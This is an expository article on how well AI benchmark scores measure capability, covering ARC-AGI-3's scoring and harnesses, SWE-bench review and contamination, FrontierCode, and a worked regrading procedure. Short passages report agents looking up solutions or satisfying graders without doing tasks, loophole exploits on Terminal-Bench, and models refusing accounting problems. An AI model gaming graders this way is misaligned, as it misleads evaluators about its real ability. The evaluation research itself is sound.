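A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for games of this kind, says the official scoring program uses this formula. The foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, like *VISTA*, gives a maximum of 1.15.

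The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. That score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize's examples use a game with five levels, although the public games have six to ten. These are the results for some possible runs:

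| Run in a five-level game | Share of levels completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels, as many actions as the human baseline | 100% | 100% |
| All five levels, twice as many actions | 100% | 25% |
| All five levels, ten times as many actions | 100% | 1% |
| First four levels, as many actions as the baseline | 80% | 66.7% |
| First three levels, twice as many actions | 60% | 10% |
| First level only, twice as many actions | 20% | 1.7% |

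In the fifth row, the model finishes 60% of the levels, but those levels carry only 6/15, or 40%, of the weight. Squaring then cuts the credit to a quarter, which leaves 10%.

The run with ten times as many actions could not happen in official testing because, to save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. That is true of the level itself, but a model stopped on one level also can't reach the later ones. If a model needed six times the human number of actions to understand the first level and then matched people on the other four, it would score about 94% without the cut-off and zero with it. Such a case may be rare, but the games are supposed to reward this kind of learning.

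ARC Prize squares the ratio because an unsquared one would give a model 50% for taking twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous. Squaring widens the gaps between the scores of models with more than half of human efficiency and narrows the gaps between those with less. A model that improves from 1.25 times the human number of actions to exactly the human number gains 36 points instead of 20. One that improves from five times the human number to four times gains 2.25 points instead of 5. The formula therefore works best for comparing models near human level, and no model was near that level in March 2026.

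### Which human to compare with

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who tried it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained that ARC Prize excluded the top player to avoid outliers. But a typical player would still have scored well below 100%.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on a level score from 1.0 to 1.15 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. And someone who easily beat the baseline on all but one level would still score below 100%, because the old cap gave no extra credit for beating it.

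ARC Prize reported that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The effect was small because the scores were small. Take a level that the second-best player finished in 20 actions and the median player in 30:

| Model's actions on the level | Old level score | New level score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 115% |
| 30 | 44% | 100% |
| 60 | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 9% |

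A model that plays exactly like the median person gains 56 points on this level. A model that needs 100 actions gains 5 points. If this is the first of five levels and that model finishes no others, its score for the game rises only from 0.3% to 0.6%. So although the change made little difference in April, it could have raised the score of a model near human level by tens of points.

The baseline is still the second-best player on levels that only two or three people finished, because ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed a level and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so on the hardest levels it reflects the typical player among the few who succeeded. METR's human times have the same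 bias.

### Memory between moves

At first, the official harness gave each model the same short instructions and no tools. After every move, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the visible reply, where the model could write notes for later turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn because it could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them.

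The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the limit leaves room for only about 42 frames, while runs can last hundreds of moves.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives only the combined gain, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. The company had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model showed a much larger effect.

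ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the Standard harness with one called Provider Adapter, which uses the same two features. These are the results on the 55 games for testing leading models, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
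| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its history, than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The effort setting changed its score by up to 45 points in Standard and by about 3 in Provider Adapter. Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens across the runs in which both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort.

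ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so the smaller differences may be noise. For example, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, which is odd. But chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 36 to 80 points that all go in the same direction.

At maximum effort and with its history preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The cap keeps most of that lead out of the score. A player who finishes a level in half the baseline number of actions scores 115% instead of the 400% they would earn without the cap. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, so the benchmark can't measure further progress.

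### The case for a bare harness

ARC Prize set out to measure efficiency. Its paper defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a model that finishes every level by trying thousands of moves should score badly, and it isn't a flaw in the formula that a plain count of finished levels would give the model a higher score. The formula follows one that robotics researchers use to score navigation, which also rewards short paths.

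ARC Prize kept the harness minimal because people who write a harness for a particular test build their own knowledge of the test into it. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argues in The Decoder's launch report that a general intelligence should be able to handle a new task without special instructions if ordinary people can.

There is good evidence for the concern about custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, BP35, it scored 0% both times. A harness can therefore do wonders for one game and nothing for the next. (BP35 is also hard for people, and only 2 of the 14 who tried it finished.)

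The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also concludes from the TR87 result that neither the models' perception of the grid nor the format of the test was holding them back. This goes too far, because Duke's harness removed one of the main limits of the official test by letting the model run its own code to search the history of its moves. One success with that help can't show that the model didn't need it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also disputes the point about perception, arguing that scores are limited by reading a grid of numbers, not by planning. The human players didn't have to read numbers because they saw a coloured picture.

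*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a purpose-built harness, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which the model scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which favours their system. The result still shows that the same model could play these games well when given a good procedure, but not that it would have come up with the procedure itself, which is what ARC Prize wants to know.

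Keeping the model's reasoning is a different kind of help because it involves no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepted this distinction after OpenAI published its results in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits. Comparisons could be less equal if companies used different settings, but Chollet accepted this as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

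The headline comparison in that article also uses scores from different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public set, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from the official leaderboard's set. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current testing policy. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the leaderboard set, which fits the paper's description better.

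The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the Standard scores of three recent models, and ARC Prize's results page gives their best scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 has the best score overall. The best scores are all so close to 100% that they barely separate the models, so the Standard harness is now more useful for ranking them. However, its scores depend partly on how well a model writes notes to use later, when it no longer has access to anything else from its earlier work.

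The higher score is the better measure of capability. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to test people and models the same way, and its human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A harness that preserves the model's reasoning is closer to those conditions. A model that fails without such a harness may still be able to learn the games, though ARC Prize can reasonably expect a future AGI to succeed without one.

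### What a score below 1% meant

The Decoder's launch report put the four leading models between 0.00% and 0.37%. The version of the foundation's paper from April, after the change of baseline, lists them at 0.10% to 0.50%:

| Model | March report | April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

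Opus went from third place to first. GPT-5.4's score fell. A more generous baseline can't lower a score by itself, so something other than the scoring rule must have changed. The ranking means very little in any case. Finishing the first level of one six-level game at human efficiency adds about 0.09 points to the average over 55 games, so a few first levels could account for all the differences between the models.

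The squared formula can't have been the main cause of the low scores, though some critics blamed it. Because of the cut-off at five times the human number of actions, any completed level earns at least 4%, so a model that completed every level would score at least 4% overall. Opus scored 0.50%, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. In a game with seven levels, the average for the public games, an eighth of the weight is about the first two levels.

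Within that limit, very different models could get this score. One might finish the first level at human efficiency in one game out of seven and get nowhere in the rest. Another might slowly finish about two levels of every game, or 30% of all levels. Only the results for individual levels can show which description is right. ARC Prize later found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If that was already true in March, the first description is closer to the truth.

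It was fair to conclude that the models of March 2026 rarely got past the opening levels when they had to play from a grid of numbers, without tools and without their earlier reasoning. But comparing a human score of 100% with an AI score below 1% was misleading, because the two figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to ARC Prize's records. OpenAI estimates from the same kind of records that the average tester would have scored 48%. These records contradict the claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that humans reliably score above 90%.

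The same misunderstanding arose with the previous version of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the "100%" reported for humans on that version also meant that at least two people had solved each task at least in part. The paper's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the tasks used for the leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-3, correcting the human score to 48% cuts the gap by about half, but humans are still far ahead of the models, which scored less than 1%.

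It is harder to say whether the launch models lacked the ability to learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize has not published Provider Adapter results for them, and Astra's gain may not apply to weaker models. Even if preserving their reasoning had tripled their scores, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores would have stayed below 2%. Opus 4.6's success on TR87 suggests that it had some of the necessary skills but could not organize them without help. The low scores were probably accurate for unaided play but too low as a measure of what these models could do with ordinary software around them.

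The scores were also a poor basis for forecasts. The best official result was 0.5% in March, 7.8% in early July, 30.2% two weeks later and 99.9% in September. Part of the September jump came from the new harness, since Astra's Standard score was 62.7%. But the formula also makes early progress hard to see. If a model took twice as many actions as humans and went from finishing one level of a seven-level game to finishing three, its score would rise from 0.9% to 5.4%.

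## When a low score is right and when corrections go too far

Most of the faults described so far make capable models look weak, but some low scores are accurate, and benchmarks also give credit for work that nobody would use. Corrections can raise scores too far if the people making them look only for errors that lower scores.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench accepts a code change if it passes the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reviews the change and decides whether to merge it into the project. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often changes that pass the tests would also pass this review.

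METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 tasks. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had originally merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from models.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR treated this as noise in the review and divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below their test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

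Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced mergeable code on about 23%. The adjusted gap is uncertain because the 68% comes from a small sample of 47 human changes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR left out of its margins of error. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

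The maintainers rejected code for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to fix the problem. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes using the test results and 8 minutes using the maintainers' stricter standard, but SWE-bench's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for precise estimates.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate how often a model's first attempt is ready to use, but weaker evidence about what the same model could do with a reviewer's comments.

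#### Changes that failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes on 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. But an OpenAI audit published shortly before had found serious flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. One task in 27 is 3.7%, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also didn't choose the 31 changes at random. And some working code is too untidy to merge, so a test can reject a correct solution that a maintainer would have rejected anyway.

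A generous correction shows roughly how much the assumption matters. Suppose the three projects had a proportional share of the flawed tasks, the models wrote working code for all of them, and the tests rejected all of it. If maintainers had merged this code as often as the code that passed, the adjusted merge rate would rise by 9 or 10 points, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. METR may well have overstated the gap, but unfair tests are unlikely to explain all of it.

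### Remembered answers

Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the benchmark's tasks or solutions. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from public projects that many companies train models on.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a tool for building websites. The tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, and it then included the setting in its solution. A programmer with only the description would have little chance of choosing the same name.

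To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, trying different prompts over 15 turns. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number. For the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

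The experiment shows that the models remembered some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, but memory may have supplied only part of each solution. GPT-5.2 could perhaps have written a working version of the Django feature without knowing its expected name. If so, an equally skilled model that hadn't seen the original would have failed the same task. Contamination can therefore offset the effect of unfair tests on one model's score while another model's score remains too low.

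Agents with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, distinguishes this from training-data contamination because it can happen even on tasks published after the model's release. CAISI searched records of its past evaluations for agents that had found solutions this way or satisfied the grader without doing the task. Successful cases seemed relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common and the search may have missed some cases.

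### A benchmark for mergeable code

A low score can also be accurate because the benchmark sets a higher standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a code change is good enough to merge, the same standard METR asked its maintainers to apply. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, developed the benchmark with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

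Every task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, and failing any of them gives a score of zero. If the change passes all the blockers, its score is

score = weight of the criteria it meets / total weight

The criteria cover more than whether the code works. Some limit which files the agent may change, and others have a language model judge the style. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

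Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid rejecting good work. On some tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which could have prevented failures like the one in pylint, where the tests required a function called `get_annotation`. The task's author also tests the grader by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference, which it should accept, and a deliberately wrong one, which it should reject.

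One task shows how strict the standard is. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer therefore made this a blocker, and Opus failed the task.

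That zero is reasonable if the question is whether the change is ready to merge. It would be badly misleading as a measure of whether Opus can write a program that prints warnings, and one reviewer comment might have been enough to fix the change.

#### Current scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and more blockers in October. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the existing code. If the user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part, for example, the agent should fix both. These are the best results of four models on the two most recent versions:

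| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with a score of 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The share of its changes that were mergeable must be at least that high, and is probably higher, because a change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style.

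Kimi K3 scores around 96% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and 17.7% on FrontierCode. Both figures can be right, because the tasks are different and FrontierCode requires much more than working code. The first score is more useful for judging whether Kimi can fix a clearly described bug, while the second is more useful to a company that wants to merge an agent's work without rewriting it.

FrontierCode can be criticized for deliberately leaving requirements unstated, which was a serious fault in SWE-bench. Cognition argues that a good engineer could infer them, whereas nobody could have inferred the name `get_annotation`. ARC Prize defended its bare harness similarly, arguing that coping without help was part of what it wanted to measure. Cognition's argument is good for the duplicate bug but less convincing for `LOG_WARNING`, where experienced programmers might disagree about whether the fault should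 block a merge.

### Rechecking only the failures

Even a careful correction can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks. A researcher rechecks the 30 failures, finds that 8 of them were correct, and reports a new score of 78. But 6 of the 70 passes were wrong, and the researcher never looked at those. The true score is

70 + 8 − 6 = 72

The original score was 2 points too low and the corrected score is 6 points too high, so the correction tripled the size of the error. The problem is easy to miss because each of the eight changes was right. Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but not lower it, however carefully someone does it.

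OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, so it was much more likely to find unfair rejections than undeserved passes. METR mainly reviewed changes that had passed, so its study has the opposite bias. Neither study alone can show how inaccurate the benchmark's scores are overall.

Rechecking every pass takes a lot of work, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. If the researcher in the example checked a random 35 of the 70 passes and found 3 wrong, the estimate for all 70 would be 6 wrong passes, with a standard error of a little over 2. The corrected score would then be about 72.

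Some benchmark maintainers have started to check passes routinely. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, anyone submitting results for version 2.0 must include a record of every passing attempt, and an attempt that exploits a loophole scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page describes a similar rule for agents that look up solutions online. These checks can only lower scores, so maintainers also need to review failures.

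Rerunning tasks creates the same bias if the tester reruns only those with bad results and keeps the better attempt. The developers of one purpose-built ARC-AGI-3 harness did this with low-scoring games. Rerunning a task after a server crash is fair as long as the tester does so whether the model was winning or losing.

### Choosing the best prompt or harness

Trying several prompts or harnesses is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, since the first one may suit it badly. But the highest score is usually partly luck, and a tester who chooses the prompt or harness with that score and then reports the same score includes that luck in the result.

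If ten prompts each give a model a 60% chance of solving any task, the best score among them will still be above 60% on average, by chance. On a test of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the best of the ten will average about 67.5%, even though that prompt is no better than the others. With 1,000 tasks, the best score would average about 62.4%. This inflation is also smaller if the model always solves some tasks and always fails others, because chance then affects fewer of the results.

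FrontierCode's scores include this kind of selection. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort, averaged the five runs, and reported the score at the best level. Epoch AI notes that the main set in version 1.1 has 100 tasks. If a model had five equally good effort levels, picking the best would raise its score by at most about 2.6 points. That is twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on that version, but much too small to explain the gap between Opus and Kimi K3.

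More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score, so testers have good reason to try several levels. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did worse on FrontierCode 2.0 at its maximum effort level, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the cheaper level below it. The drop may be a real effect of too much reasoning, or it may be noise. Reporting the better result assumes the drop is real without testing it.

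Testers can remove this bias by setting aside some tasks before they start, choosing the prompt on the rest, and reporting its score on the held-out tasks. In the example with ten equal prompts, the winner would average 60% on the held-out tasks, because luck on one group of tasks doesn't carry over to another. If one prompt really were better, it would keep most of its advantage on the held-out tasks and lose only the part due to luck.

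Holding out half of the 100 tasks makes the final score less precise, raising its standard error from 4.9 to 6.9 points. The held-out tasks also work only once, because a tester who dislikes the result, adjusts the prompt and tries again is now using them to choose the prompt. Keeping a benchmark private, as Cognition does, protects it against contamination but not against this reuse.

Held-out tasks matter even more for harnesses, because engineers can build the solution to a particular test into the software. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 game on which the Duke harness sharply raised Claude Opus 4.6's score would have greatly overestimated how much that harness helped in general.

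### Signs of a real limit

A low score is more likely to reflect a real limit of the model if it stays low when testers change the procedure. On HealthBench, extra tokens soon stopped helping, so the remaining errors are unlikely to come from a shortage of tokens. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, rose to nearly 100% once the harness preserved the model's reasoning, so its lower score with the Standard harness reflected a limit of the model and harness together.

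The changes have to affect the part of the procedure that might be at fault. Ten new prompts will not help if the answer key is wrong, and a larger token budget would not have helped the model whose output RedSage-Bench cut off at the first newline. A score that stays low with a larger token budget, a different harness and a different grader is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than one that stays low through ten versions of the same prompt.

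If a low score is right, the transcripts, which are the full records of what a model wrote and did, should also show substantive errors. An agent makes a mistake that matters to the user when it fixes a bug in one function but leaves the same bug in the next. It also does so when its code doesn't solve the reported problem, as METR's maintainers found with some changes that had passed every test. A response that stops in mid-sentence, or a working function with an unexpected name, is weak evidence about the model's ability.

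Even a real limit may apply only under the conditions tested. The Tower of Hanoi failures show both signs of a real limit, but only when models write out long lists of moves without tools.

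## How to check a metric against capability

A fault early in an evaluation pipeline can hide a later one. Nobody noticed CORE-Bench's grading errors, for example, until agents became good enough to finish the tasks. A tester who suspects that a score is too low should therefore check the pipeline in order, from the wording of the task to the final number.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 200 accounting problems right, a score of 40%. In each problem, the model receives a small company's accounts as files, can run short programs on them, and must report one figure, such as the year's operating profit. This benchmark is hypothetical, but researchers have found all of its faults in real ones.

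### Stating the capability and the conditions

The tester starts by writing down what the score should measure, because a tester who waits for the results can pick whichever definition suits them. The definition could be "The model can calculate a named figure from a small company's accounts, using Python, without internet access and with enough tokens to finish." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from ten governments and blocs in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, puts this step before the choice of a benchmark.

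Testers can also use the definition to settle grading disputes that software can't. In one CTI-Bench task, the model must name the hacking group that carried out an attack. The benchmark's software calculates a strict score and a lenient one that also credits related groups. Berriche and colleagues found that the same 50 answers from one model scored 44% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one. The right choice depends on whether the tester cares about identifying the exact group.

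A benchmark's code can set different test conditions from those in its documentation, so a check should cover both. According to CyberMetric's paper, the software picks each token partly at random, but the published script in effect always takes the most likely token. Switching between the two settings changed Primus-Merged's result on 274 of 500 questions and its score by 40 points. The inference engine, the program that runs the model's calculations, can also affect the score. Verma cites a survey in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five engines, with the same weights and prompts.

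The tester also needs separate problems for trying out changes. The International Network suggests using a handful for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a test of 200 problems, that would leave only 40 to 60 for the score, with a standard error of 6 to 8 points. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of problems matters more. In the accounting example, the tester has 50 spare problems for experiments and keeps all 200 for the score.

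### Testing the test

A reference solution is a correct answer written by the benchmark's designers. The tester runs all 200 reference solutions through the extractor and grader that will handle the model's responses. If any fail, some problems are impossible to get right.

Grading the reference solution won't reveal a grader that accepts only that solution, like the pylint tests that required one particular function name. The tester therefore also grades some correct solutions that use other methods, and some deliberately wrong solutions.

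Next, an accountant works through 20 of the spare problems with the same instructions, files and tools as the model, and submits answers through the same software. A person may notice missing information or contradictory instructions that the designers overlooked. In SecEval, for example, the general instructions ask for all the correct answers, but the wording of some questions suggests there is only one. Berriche and colleagues found that eight models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the 927 questions with several right answers, and earned nothing for them. The accountant gets 19 of the 20 right, so the problems seem solvable as written.

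In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR (2024) recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model and checking that the score is about as expected. A more demanding check uses a password-locked model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure gives the same score with and without the password, it can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. METR considers this check useful but doesn't require it.

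Testing a familiar model can also reveal problems with the service that runs it. Some services store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, or format prompts incorrectly. The International Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

### Sorting the failures

The model then attempts the 200 problems. Software that records only right and wrong answers would show 120 failures. A more detailed log shows what happened to each response:

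| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| Marked right | 80 |
| Read and marked wrong | 61 |
| Cut off at the token limit | 44 |
| No readable answer | 12 |
| Refused | 3 |

Only 61 of the 120 failures are answers that the grader read and rejected, and some of those answers may be correct. The other 59 failures are weak evidence of whether the model can do the accounting.

Dropping those 59 responses from the total would raise the score to 80 out of 141, or 57%. This would be wrong because it assumes that the model would do equally well on the problems it didn't finish, which may be harder. AthenaBench, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, leaves unreadable answers out of the total on one of its tasks. When Berriche and colleagues put them back and gave them the lowest possible mark, the scores of the nine affected models fell by a median of 55.9 points.

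Refusals should be reported separately because their meaning depends on the purpose of the test. METR treats ethical refusals as failures that should be fixed, since a small amount of extra training would probably remove them. An accounting firm that buys the model and uses it without that training would still get the refusals. The tester in the example counts the three refusals as failures and lists them on their own line.

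### Raising the budget and changing the harness

The tester doubles the token budget and lets each of the 44 truncated responses continue from where it stopped. This produces 21 more right answers. Doubling the budget again adds 3, and a third doubling adds none. The score has levelled off at 104 out of 200, or 52%.

If the service can't continue a response, the tester should rerun all 200 problems with the larger budget, because rerunning only those 44 would give the model a second try at them.

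McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, point out that a score can also level off because of other limits, such as a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of long conversations. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five main ones, they raised token budgets to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level, had the model summarize long conversations, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. Allowing repeated submissions improved performance on every benchmark.

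In some of these runs, the software showed the model whether each submission was right, which an accountant working on new accounts would not know. McFadyen and colleagues also ran the five main benchmarks without this feedback, and those results are a better guide to how a model would do on new accounts.

The tester then runs the 200 problems in a second harness. The model gets 102 right instead of 104, and 16 individual results change. Rerunning the first harness changes 15 results, so there is no sign that either harness suits this model badly. A full second run is expensive, but running only the 50 spare problems would reveal a very large gap, such as the 44 points between GPT-5.4's two scores on CORE-Bench.

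### Re-scoring and reading transcripts

The tester can look for extraction errors without running the model again, by applying another extractor to the stored responses. In the example, the original extractor fails on figures with a currency sign or a thousands separator. A better one, developed on the spare problems, changes 11 marks from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The score rises by 10, to 114 out of 200, or 57%. Verma recommends reporting the changes in both directions, because many changes can cancel out and leave a small net change.

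Re-scoring can't detect problems with how the software obtained the responses. When Berriche and colleagues changed the prompts and settings on AthenaBench, the new ranking of their ten models had a correlation of 0.34 with the original. When they changed only the extraction, the correlation was 0.99. An auditor who only re-scored the stored outputs would have concluded that this benchmark's ranking was stable.

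There are now 86 failures left, and the tester reads the transcripts. METR divides failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. They include software bugs, and agents that stop halfway to wait for a human who isn't there.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes on other tasks.

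METR says a model's failure may be spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct the mistake, or if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. A low success rate even on easy tasks also suggests that the tester hasn't brought out the model's abilities.

The tester pays most attention to problems that no model has solved, as Kapoor advised after the CORE-Bench regrading. Some of these don't specify whether to treat a lease as debt. Both treatments are common, but the answer key accepts only one.

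Before giving the model credit for these answers, the tester writes a rule that either treatment is right when the question doesn't specify one. The tester has read only failures so far, and correcting only those can push a score too high, so the next step is to apply the rule to both failures and passes.

### Regrading blind samples

The tester draws 30 of the 86 failures and 30 of the 114 passes at random, mixes them, removes the original marks and gives them to an accountant to grade. The accountant finds that 3 of the failures are right and 1 of the passes is wrong. Applying those rates to all the responses gives

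114 + 86 × 3/30 − 114 × 1/30 = 118.8

or about 59% of the 200 problems.

| Stage | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 80 | 40% |
| Larger token budget | 104 | 52% |
| Better extraction | 114 | 57% |
| Blind regrading (estimate) | 119 | 59% |

The last correction is much less certain than the others because it depends on four responses. Its standard error is about 5 problems, or 2.5 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the 57% could be up to about 7 points too low or 2.5 points too high. The regrading therefore doesn't show that the grader is biased in either direction, but it makes a large bias unlikely.

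If the tester wants to generalize to similar accounting problems, the choice of these 200 adds a standard error of about 3.5 points. Together, the two sources of error give a 95% interval from about 51% to 68%. Doubling the regraded samples would nearly halve the regrading error but narrow the interval only slightly, so adding new problems would help more. If the tester had also asked each question in several wordings, the answers to one question would not be independent. Jo and Wilson handle this with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data while keeping all versions of a question together.

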